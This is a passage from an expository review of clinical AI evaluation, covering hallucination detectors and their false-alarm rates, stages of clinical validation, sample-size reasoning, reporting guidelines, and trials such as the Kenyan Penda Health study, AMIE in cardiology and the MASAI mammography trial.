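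Clinicians may also lose expertise if they stop practising without AI. Ben Shitrit and colleagues cite a 2025 colonoscopy study in which doctors who had used AI intermittently for three months found precancerous growths less often in examinations without it than before. The study was observational, so other changes over the same period could have contributed.

There is concern that clinicians still in training may never develop the skill to catch AI errors. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany, nearly all of whom used AI at least weekly. Most said that the decision remained theirs, and many checked answers against guidelines, but three described cases where an answer had come close to strongly influencing them. Some also said that a doctor needs enough knowledge to notice when an answer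 is wrong. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* raises the same concern about emergency doctors, but the warnings it cites come largely from opinion pieces and surveys. Measuring the effect would require following trainees for years and testing them without AI.

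## Does detecting hallucinations make clinical AI reliable and interpretable?

Clinicians miss many of a model's wrong answers, so software that flags doubtful ones could help. Papers on hallucination detectors often make stronger claims. Kapadia and Masum (2026), in *Agentic Hallucination Risk Scoring for Medical LLMs*, call their method a "deployable, interpretable, and configurable post hoc safety paradigm for reliable medical AI implementation". The method calculates five measures of uncertainty for each answer and passes doubtful answers to a second model, which adds medical knowledge. They tested it on biomedical questions, not in a clinic. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows".

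Other papers claim that detecting hallucinations helps make AI interpretable. *Evaluating Hallucination and Diagnostic Reliability of LLMs* (Hazra, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) presents its scores for hallucination and reasoning as "supporting greater interpretability". A survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), cites a paper whose title calls explainability and uncertainty "two sides of the same coin". Reliability and interpretability are different properties, so the claim about each needs its own argument.

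### The argument for reliability

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The errors that matter in clinical use are hallucinations.
2. Detectors find hallucinations in clinical material.
3. False alarms are few enough for staff to handle.
4. A flag leads to the right action.
5. Adding a detector therefore makes a clinical AI system reliable.

A hallucination detector can leave most harmful errors in place because partial failures compound. Suppose hallucinations cause half of all harmful errors, the detector flags 80% of those errors, and clinicians respond correctly to 70% of the flags. The detector then prevents 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 28% of harmful errors, without accounting for the harm that false alarms do.

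### Harmful errors that are not hallucinations

Acharya and colleagues call hallucination "a critical threat to the reliability demanded in high-stakes medical settings", but it is not the only one. In the Kenyan clinics, even a perfect hallucination detector would have missed more than half of the harmful responses. Comparing the advice with guidelines would not have caught all the rest. Agweyu and colleagues report that the model's management guidance matched local guidelines in all but 14 of the 1,469 visits. At least 101 of the 115 harmful responses therefore came from visits where the guidance as a whole matched the guidelines.

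Automated reviewers also tend to miss faulty clinical reasoning. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compared physicians with two versions of a language-model reviewer on 100 draft replies to patients. Physicians found errors in 57 drafts, while the two versions found them in 43 and 36. Both versions reported fewer clinical-reasoning errors than the physicians did (43 and 36, compared with 54) but more communication problems (37 and 32, compared with 16).

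A correct diagnosis can also rest on bad reasoning. Hazra and colleagues gave four models 30 cases with medical images and found that even when the models diagnosed correctly, their explanations often did not fit the features a clinician would expect. A detector that checks only the diagnosis would pass these answers, although the same reasoning could lead to a wrong diagnosis for another patient.

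Developers can respond by making the detector check for more kinds of error. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a detector with seven separate checkers, including ones for faulty logic, omitted details and unsafe doses. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system that flags unsupported sentences in medical summaries and highlights important source sentences that the summaries seem to have left out.

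CARE detected 89% to 92% of the omissions in five sets of documents, but it sometimes highlighted most of the source text to do so. For one hospital's discharge summaries, it highlighted an average of 236 of the 359 source sentences, so a clinician checking them would have to reread most of the record. For radiology reports, which are short, it highlighted about two of eight sentences.

The premise therefore holds best for a narrow task, such as checking that the record supports everything in a summary. Ye and colleagues limit their claims for CuraView to this kind of task and exclude general diagnosis. The premise fails for treatment advice, as the Kenyan review showed.

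### Whether detectors work on clinical material

A detector that does well on trivia may fail in medicine. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites its researchers' earlier finding that general-purpose detectors failed on clinical hallucinations. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.48 to 0.49 on questions about endoscopy images, no better than guessing. ReXTrust, a detector that reads the model's hidden states, scored above 0.79 for all five models.

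Subtle errors are harder to detect than crude ones. *CareGuardAI* (2026) reports that its detector reliably caught invented mechanisms but was less sensitive to false statements that sounded plausible in context. *HalluCXR* (2026) found that a keyword-based detector for chest X-ray answers caught 68% to 85% of the outputs that a language model judged to contain hallucinations, but tended to miss mistakes in reasoning. Tests on planted errors may hide this weakness. *Med-HEAL* (2026) criticises existing medical benchmarks because their hallucinations are not clinically realistic.

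The most informative test of a detector on realistic errors comes from cardiology. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about four European guidelines without access to their text. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims and compared each claim with passages retrieved from the guidelines. The researchers ran each of four search methods three times, producing 1,920 answers. They audited all 606 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had flagged, and a physician who could not see its verdicts reviewed 100 of the claims it had accepted.

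Only 284 of the 606 flags (47%) were real hallucinations. Based on the physician's review, an estimated 3.2% of the accepted claims were also wrong (confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%), or about 452 of 14,274. The checker therefore caught roughly 284 of 736 wrong claims, or 39%. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only five errors in the physician's sample, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 75%. The five errors were small and plausible. Two gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170.

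Three runs of the checker together caught 71% to 80% of the hallucinations that the audit had confirmed, compared with 36% to 41% for a single run. But the design suggests that each run began with a newly written answer. If so, some of the errors that a single run "missed" were not in that run's answer.

Comparing a model's repeated answers doesn't reveal a mistake that it makes every time. Errors already in a patient's record also go undetected when the model's output is checked against that record. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) shows how such errors could become more common. Researchers inserted AI-written notes with tentative, unsupported diagnoses into patients' records, and other models carried these diagnoses into their summaries. Standard metrics did not detect the problem, and a claim checker would find support for such a diagnosis in the AI-written note.

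Moving a detector to a new hospital raises the same difficulty as moving a sepsis model. CARE addresses this with a conformal guarantee, which limits the average probability that a summary contains an unflagged hallucination. With the limit set at 15%, the measured rate on new documents was 6% to 13%. Bedi, Lin and colleagues recalibrate CARE for each setting. The guarantee applies to errors as labelled by GPT-5. On 46 documents that clinicians annotated, CARE flagged 88% of the hallucinated sentences.

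Some detectors find many hallucinations in clinical text, but a hospital can rely on a sensitivity figure only if it was measured on the hospital's own documents and on errors that models made spontaneously.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a hospital runs a detector on 10,000 AI responses, of which 3.4% contain a hallucination, the rate in the Kenyan review. The detector has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which is better than most of the medical results described so far.

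- 340 responses contain a hallucination. The detector flags 272 of them and misses 68.
- 9,660 responses do not. The detector flags 966 of them.
- The total is 1,238 flags, of which 272 (22%) are right.

A second check or a severity filter changes these numbers in different ways.

| Arrangement | Flags | Right flags | Share right | Hallucinations not shown to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 1,238 | 272 | 22% | 68 |
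| Second check, equally accurate, with independent errors | 315 | 218 | 69% | 122 |
| Second check that performs as in the cardiology study | 671 | 224 | 33% | 116 |
| Filter that shows only serious matters | 545 | 120 | 22% | 30 serious, 190 minor |

A second check removes false alarms efficiently if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. In the cardiology study, the two models evidently made mistakes on the same claims, and both used the same retrieved passages. When GPT-5.4 re-examined the first model's 606 flags, it kept 234 of the 284 correct ones, but it also kept 149 of the 322 false alarms. It disputed only 11 of 300 claims that the first model had accepted. Any second check also loses some real hallucinations. Here it dropped 50 correct flags, so the number of hallucinations that staff never see rises from 68 to well over 100.

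The severity filter in the table assumes that 44% of hallucinations are serious, as Asgari and colleagues found in clinical notes, and that the same share of false alarms concern serious matters. It cuts the workload by more than half but does not change the share of flags that are correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (Doshi, 2026) proposes scoring answers by their risky content, such as treatment instructions and high-risk drugs, without judging whether the answers are correct. A filter based on these scores would therefore keep false alarms about warfarin as well as real errors.

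The share of flags that are correct also falls as the underlying model improves, to 7% if only 1% of responses contain a hallucination. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) offers a guaranteed limit on false alarms, but this doesn't solve the problem because it limits the share of sound answers that the detector flags. A limit of 10% would still permit all 966 false alarms in the example.

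In two evaluations, most hallucination flags appear to have been wrong. CARE's published rates imply that between 22% and 49% of its flags were right, depending on the type of document. Duke University's health system tested a similar checker on Scout, a tool that answers questions about a patient's record. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues manually reviewed 187 claims from five patients' outputs. The checker had flagged 17 of these claims, 11 of them wrongly, and all 170 claims it accepted were correct.

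Some false alarms occur because the standard for detecting hallucinations is too strict. If a doctor and patient discuss metformin and a blood test for long-term sugar levels, a strict detector may flag a note that mentions diabetes because nobody said the word. *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, a white paper from Abridge, which sells AI note-writing software, classes the mention of diabetes as a reasonable inference. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) likewise argues that strict rules about what counts as support misclassify medical inference as fabrication. But a looser rule lets through more bad inferences, and clinicians may disagree about which inferences are reasonable.

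Other apparent false alarms may be real errors that the human reviewer missed. *One note in three* (2026) cites a vendor's study in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%. The same paper used several passes of language models to find and verify errors in notes from three AI scribes already in use. Human reviewers upheld 32 of 33 sampled findings, which is far better than 22%, but a physician author with a conflict of interest did most of the checking, and the sample doesn't measure how many errors the models missed.

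A detector can be useful even when most of its flags are wrong. If checking one response takes two minutes, checking the 1,238 flagged responses in the example takes 41 hours, or about nine minutes for each hallucination found. Reading all 10,000 responses would take 333 hours, or nearly an hour for each. Checking flags therefore works well for a quality team that reviews records afterwards, but much less well for a clinician who has to stop work for flags that are wrong four times out of five.

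### What happens after a flag

Some systems act on a detector's flags automatically. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), a model revised its summaries using a detector's feedback, which reduced hallucinations by 29% with one detector and 19% with another. Abridge's system corrects or deletes unsupported claims before the clinician sees the draft, and it can also dismiss a flag as a false alarm.

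Automatic correction can turn a false alarm into an error. In the cardiology study, a model rewrote every flagged claim, up to three times. At the end, 49 genuine errors were still flagged, and correction had introduced 17 of them (35%). Masimov and colleagues traced much of this damage to the checker, which had rejected correct claims and so caused the model to rewrite them.

They also report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, and conclude that the process reduced hallucinated content roughly tenfold. But that count includes only errors that the checker was still flagging. It leaves out an estimated 452 wrong claims that the checker had accepted, about one for every four answers. The process did reduce the errors that the checker noticed, but the reduction in all errors was much smaller.

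Other systems leave the decision to a clinician. Bedi, Lin and colleagues tested one such system, CARE, in a preliminary study of 75 clinician reviews. With its highlights, coverage of omissions rose from 50.4% to 79.0% with no increase in review time. The share that clinicians detected themselves rose less, to 60.3%, so clinicians don't always recognise an omission even when it is highlighted.

Flags save time only if clinicians read the unflagged text less carefully. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports that they considered as good as their own. Review took as long as before, because the physicians remained responsible for the content and checked everything. If they had trusted the unflagged parts, they would have saved time but risked automation bias by treating the absence of a flag as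 a sign that the text was correct.

Interfaces can make flags less disruptive. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes a later version of the Kenyan tool that uses traffic-light colors. Green requires no action, yellow is advisory, and red requires the clinician to review the matter. However, clinicians get no warning when the software marks a dangerous error green.

The general argument fails because a detector can't make a system reliable when most harmful errors are outside its scope. But for a specified task in which the output should rest on a known source, a detector tested on local documents can lower the rate of unsupported statements. In the worked example, 3.4% of all responses contain a hallucination, compared with 0.8% of the unflagged ones (68 of 8,762). This is a substantial benefit for a hospital that has the staff to check the flagged 12%. The hospital still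 has to establish separately that the system omits little, advises safely and performs well across patient groups.

### The argument for interpretability

This argument is shorter:

1. A flag shows where an output lacks support.
2. Knowing where an output lacks support is part of understanding it.
3. A detector therefore makes the output more interpretable.

The second premise is reasonable, because understanding an output includes knowing what it means for the case. A clinician who learns that nothing in the chart supports "no history of bleeding" understands that sentence better, and she knows not to rely on it when she prescribes for the woman on warfarin.

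The first premise is true of only some detectors. A semantic entropy of 0.90 nats shows that the model's answers disagree, but not whether the drug, the dose or the length of treatment is in doubt, or what evidence would settle the matter. A score from a probe gives the clinician even less information. She can't see how the model reached its answer or how the detector judged it. Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations also applies here, since the detector is sometimes wrong and the user can't tell when.

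Kapadia and Masum, who use the term "interpretable," report that entropy was the main signal separating the answers their system escalated from those it did not. This finding helps explain why the detector escalated an answer, but not why the medical model gave that answer.

Detectors that check individual claims have a better case for being called interpretable. Scout attaches a citation to each claim and displays the relevant passage from the patient's notes on an "evidence card". Abridge's detector and Chung and colleagues' VeriFact system both give written reasons for each verdict, and a separate Abridge feature lets clinicians see the evidence behind a summary. Language models generate the written reasons, which may not describe how the detector reached its verdict, but a clinician who can see the passage can judge the claim herself.

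The detector's decisions can also be interpretable. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a detector that breaks a summary into small propositions and uses logic to check each against its counterpart in the patient's record. If a summary gives a patient's kidney filtration rate as 60 and the record has 25 for the same date, a reader can see why the program marked the claim "not supported". The approach suits drugs, doses and test results better than vague statements about how a patient is doing.

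Evidence helps only if it is relevant and people read it properly. In the dermatology study, Chanda and colleagues report that physicians judged 61% of the individual sources to support the system's answer. Apparent support for a wrong answer often persuaded physicians to give up a right one. More fundamentally, evidence shows whether a claim is supported, but not why the model made it. For example, a model may copy a diagnosis from a hint in the question, and the chart may still support it.

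Another defence is that stated uncertainty is a form of transparency, because a system that discloses when it is likely to be wrong is more open about its limits than one that always sounds equally confident. Some evidence suggests that stated uncertainty is informative. Jain, Gupta and colleagues, in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, found that two leading models were less confident on the medical questions where they abstained, so their abstentions were not random.

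To help a clinician, the hospital has to convert the signal into error rates for her patients. She can't tell how much checking an answer needs from an entropy score of 0.90 alone, but she can judge this if she knows that about one in five flagged answers at her hospital contains an unsupported claim, compared with one in 130 unflagged answers. Reporting these rates is transparency in the strict sense, because it discloses how the system performed in tests. The rates become misleading once the model, the patients or the documents change enough to alter them.

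Detecting hallucinations therefore helps clinicians check a model's outputs. A claim-level detector with links to evidence helps a clinician judge how far to rely on an output, and a calibrated warning helps her decide how cautious to be. Neither faithfully explains why the model produced the output, so neither would have revealed a fault like the asthma rule.

### Studies of detectors in use

Few studies have examined hallucination detectors in clinical use. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* included 21 sources, only five of which were empirical studies or model evaluations.

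Some hospitals use detectors to check what a system has already produced. Stanford's health system built ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask a language model about a patient's record. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, ran a checker adapted from VeriFact on a 10% sample of conversations from September to December 2025. In 719 summaries, it found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half of the summaries had one unsupported claim or none.

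This shows that a hospital can run a detector on live output at scale. The analysis used stored conversations, so it couldn't have prevented an error. The rate also depends on the checker's accuracy. If its flags were wrong as often as those of Duke's checker, the true rate would be about 0.8 per summary. However, Duke's manual review covered only five patients.

Hospitals have good reason to automate error detection, because users rarely report problems. Griot et al., in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, found that feedback declined once their system was in routine use. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, had ratings for only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions with a system at a US academic hospital. They trained a model to predict, before the system answered, whether the user would give the answer a thumbs-down. The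 model's AUROC was 0.72 over 19 weeks of later use.

That study tested its predictions on future queries, which is a strength. But a thumbs-down measures dissatisfaction, and users may dislike a correct answer or approve of a wrong one. Adding the user's profession, the user's department and the model in use to the query text raised the AUROC by 16%, which suggests that the predictor partly learned who tends to complain. Unell and colleagues estimated the effect of having the system abstain on risky queries but did not test it on users.

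The detector that is perhaps the most widely used has the least public evidence. Abridge's software was in more than 150 health systems by August 2025, according to *Abridge Outlines Approach to Eliminating AI Hallucinations in Clinical Notes* (Pennic, 2025). The company reports that its detector caught 97% of unsupported claims on an internal benchmark, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. The benchmark includes claims that the company altered to make them unsupported. The white paper gives no false-alarm rate. Without one, the 97% means little, because a program that flagged every sentence would catch 100%. The paper also gives no results from notes in routine use.

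Duke's trial of Scout was randomised, but it compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who had only the ordinary record. None of these studies compared clinicians who had a detector with clinicians who used the same AI without one in routine care. A study that did so would have to measure:

- errors of every kind in the final record, including omissions and unsafe advice, and how many of them could have harmed a patient;
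- errors in unflagged outputs, using a random sample that reviewers read without knowing the detector's verdict;
- the share of flags that are right, and how many each clinician receives in a shift;
- what clinicians do after right flags, after false alarms and when an error carries no flag;
- the time that clinicians spend on review;
- whether the results hold at other hospitals and after each change of model.

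Measuring missed errors takes a lot of reviewing. In the worked example, a reviewer who read 100 unflagged responses would have a 46% chance of finding no hallucinations, and would have to read about 1,300 to expect ten. Masimov and colleagues suggest a design that requires less of it. A second model disputed some of the claims that their checker had accepted, and 3 of the 11 disputed claims were wrong, compared with 2 of 89 others. A hospital could therefore review every disputed output and a random sample of the rest, then weight the two groups by their true sizes. It would also need at least two reviewers for each output, because a single unaided clinician may miss most of the errors.

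## What clinical validation requires and what trials have found

Clinical validation is evidence that a system performs acceptably for its intended use with real patients or users. Hallucination detectors need it as much as sepsis alarms and prescribing assistants do. No single study can provide all the evidence, so researchers usually gather it in stages, starting with studies that put no patient at risk.

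### Stages of evidence

| Stage | What researchers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | Run the system on stored cases with known outcomes | Accuracy on those cases | Whether the accuracy holds elsewhere |
| Other sites | Repeat the test on records from other hospitals | Whether accuracy carries over | Whether the system works on live data |
| Silent running | Run it on current patients but hide the output from staff | Accuracy on live data, and how many alerts staff would get | How staff would respond |
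| Prospective study | Let staff use it and record what they do | How staff follow, override or misread it | Whether patients would have done as well without it |
| Randomised trial | Decide by chance who gets the system | The effect of having the system | Rare harms, other settings and later versions |
| Monitoring after release | Track errors and outcomes in routine use | Rare harms and gradual decline | What caused a change |

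Testing on stored records is cheap, but the records can be tidier than live data. A blood result timestamped 9:00 may not have reached the software until 10:30, and staff may have corrected an entry days later. Running the software silently on live data exposes such problems before anyone acts on the output, but it can't reveal automation bias because no clinician sees the advice.

A prospective study can be useful even without randomisation. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A case with a high AI score could go to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it, so the researchers could count the cancers that only the AI had picked up. But the AI read every woman's mammograms, so the study had no comparison group to show how women would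 have fared without it.

Researchers can create a comparison group by randomising patients, clinicians or whole clinics. Randomising clinicians stops a doctor from applying what she learned from the tool to patients who were meant to go without it. However, this requires a larger trial, because patients of the same clinician tend to resemble each other and each one adds less information. A randomised trial can also have clinicians work on past cases, so that no patient is affected.

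### How many cases are enough

If a system produces harmful output at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / n

A team that reviews 300 answers and finds none harmful can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates of harmful answers above about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no harmful answers in 300 would be 4.9% (0.99³⁰⁰). A hospital that generates 10,000 answers a month could therefore still be getting 100 harmful ones. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 answers with none harmful.

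These limits are too low if the cases are not independent. Duke's reviewers found no errors in the 170 claims their checker accepted, so by the rule the true error rate could be as high as 1.8%. But the claims came from five patients, and errors may cluster in a few complicated records. The limit also doubles if reviewers recognise only half of the harmful answers.

Comparing two groups takes far more cases. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

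n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A trial needs about 2,300 patients per group to detect a drop in an event rate from 2% to 1%, and about 10,800 per group to detect a drop to 1.5%. These figures don't allow for patients who share a clinician.

### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Readers can judge a study only if its report says what the researchers did. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists the reporting guidelines for different types of AI study and sets out 27 items to report in studies of prediction models. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) adapts that list to language models. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adds 18 new or modified items to an older checklist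 for diagnostic tests. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a review of AI in cancer treatment, summarises DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI, the two guidelines for studies of AI in live use.

| Guideline | Where it applies | Examples of what researchers should report |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Building or testing a prediction model | Source and dates of the data, missing data, measures of discrimination and calibration, results for key patient groups |
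| TRIPOD-LLM | Building or testing a language model, including in care | Model version, prompts and settings, date of the test for closed models, who judged the answers and how far they agreed |
| STARD-AI | Measuring the accuracy of an AI diagnostic test | How the researchers handled the datasets, how they evaluated the test, bias and fairness |
| DECIDE-AI | First small-scale use in live care | Safety, and how people work with the system |
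| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials | How users interact with the system, what skills they need, an analysis of its errors |

None of these lists measures a study's quality, since a study can report every item and still have too few patients or the wrong comparison. Collins and colleagues direct readers to a separate tool for judging bias. The DECIDE-AI checklist omits interpretability. The experts who developed it had no generally accepted way to measure interpretability, and some argued that an output's clinical value may not depend on it.

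Researchers don't always follow the guidelines. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight studies of chatbots. One study cited TRIPOD-LLM, and none published its prompts in full. Without the full prompts, nobody can repeat the tests, and the note-writing experiments showed that changing the prompt can multiply the number of hallucinations.

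### The randomised trial in Kenya

The earlier review of Penda Health's AI Consult tool had no comparison group. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that did have one, run in 16 of the company's clinics between April and July 2025. The trial used the later, traffic-light version of the tool, which ran GPT-4o automatically as the clinician typed, with instructions meant to keep its advice in line with Kenyan guidelines.

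The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to have the tool and 51 to go without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two family physicians then judged each reported event without knowing whether the clinician had used AI.

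| | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The raw odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool (odds ratio 1.08). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the difference was not statistically significant.

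The two figures point in opposite directions probably because the two groups drew different shares of their patients from each clinic. Random assignment balanced the number of clinicians in each group but not the number of patients at each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients treated with the tool and 9% of those treated without it, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%, respectively. Agweyu and colleagues do not discuss the reversal, but an invented example with two clinics shows how it can happen.

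| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool reduces failures in both clinics, but it looks harmful in the combined figures because most patients treated with it attended the clinic where failure was more common. Adjustment compares patients within each clinic and prevents a few busy clinicians with many failures from dominating the result.

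The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it depends on a statistical model, and each clinic had only about six clinicians to compare. Also adjusting for patients' age, sex and diagnosis, the time of the visit and the clinician's experience gave an odds ratio of 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03). Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but that agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model that produced them pulls each clinic's result towards the overall average.

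The interval of 0.55 to 1.08 is compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds. In absolute terms, the researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The result does not establish whether the tool helps patients.

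Some features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. Clinicians who shared a building could pass on what they had learned from the tool, and a software error briefly gave some of the comparison group access to it. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, which may leave less room for improvement than at a clinic without audits. The researchers lost track of 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the comparison group, and the missing data could have shifted the result in either direction.

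### Better decisions and better outcomes

The same trial found clearer effects on what clinicians wrote. Reviewers rated 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan when clinicians had the tool. Part of this improvement may come from the model's own writing, because clinicians could copy its suggestions into the record. Correct antibiotic use and the treatment of high blood pressure did not differ between the groups. Spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 in model fees per consultation.

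Better plans can leave outcomes almost unchanged because most patients in primary care recover anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of visits end with a poor plan, and that treatment fails for 4% of those patients and 1.5% of the others, or 2% overall. A tool that corrects a quarter of the poor plans would lower the failure rate only to 1.875%. By the formula above, a trial would need about 190,000 patients per group to detect that change.

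Clinicians also have to act on the advice. The expert panel examined 1,000 of the tool's red alerts, the most serious kind. It rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases and partly in 57%. The panel considered the clinicians' decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of the cases.

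The researchers recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths across the trial, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. By the rule of three, when no such event occurs in 4,693 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,600. Penda's clinics handled 78,366 consultations in three months of 2024, so a rate at that limit would mean about 50 serious harms a quarter. Comparing the groups directly gives little more certainty, since the odds ratio for death or hospital admission was 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94. Agweyu and colleagues state that the trial was too small to detect rare harms and did not establish that the two ways of working are equally safe.

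### AMIE and complex heart disease

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google, helps general cardiologists assess patients who may have an inherited disease of the heart muscle. Such diseases can cause sudden death in young adults, and few hospitals have specialists in them. For this study, AMIE was built on the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash.

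The researchers used the records of 107 patients whom a Stanford clinic had already seen. Two general cardiologists from a group of nine assessed each case. One of the two, chosen at random, had AMIE's written assessment and could ask it questions in a chat window. Specialists in inherited heart disease then compared the two cardiologists' assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE.

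| Specialists' judgement | With AMIE | Without AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall (22 ties) | 50 (46.7%) | 35 (32.7%) |
| Contained a clinically significant error | 14 (13.1%) | 26 (24.3%) |
| Left out important content | 19 (17.8%) | 40 (37.4%) |

The reductions in errors and omissions are the most convincing results. The evidence for the overall preference is weaker than its reported P value of 0.02 suggests. The test treated the two percentages as if they came from separate sets of cases, but they came from the same set, and each case could count for only one side. A two-sided test on the 85 cases where the specialists had a preference gives a P value of about 0.13, so the overall preference could easily be due to chance.

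The cardiologists reported a clinically significant hallucination by AMIE in 6.5% of cases. In one case, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that the scan report did not mention, then corrected itself when the cardiologist questioned it. The 6.5% includes only hallucinations that the cardiologists noticed, and experiments with wrong advice suggest that clinicians miss many. The cardiologists also reported saving time in half of the cases, but this was their own impression.

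All of these results concern written assessments. Nobody treated a patient on the basis of AMIE's advice, and the cardiologists could not take a history or examine anyone. The specialists who judged the assessments came from the institution where AMIE's instructions were developed, although they did not develop them. O'Sullivan and colleagues do not consider language models ready for safe use in live care, and they acknowledge that specialists' preferences cannot show that patients benefit.

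### The MASAI mammography trial

The MASAI trial came closer to measuring patient outcomes. It randomised 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by the AI system Transpara. In the AI-supported group, Transpara scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores.

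*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial whose main outcome was interval cancer, which is cancer diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. The trial used this outcome because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so an AI that flags more cancers is not necessarily better for women.

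| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is not much worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher with AI. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is below 1.20, AI support met this criterion. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* carries the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial, but the difference could be due to chance.

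Screening with AI support also detected more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups.

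AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only 0.2. The rest of the extra tumours might have appeared at a later screening, or never. Most of the rise in sensitivity came from the extra detections, because sensitivity is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found. With AI, it was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80%. The expert panel considers a genuine benefit more likely than overdiagnosis, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. However, a tumour that would never have caused harm could also have these features.

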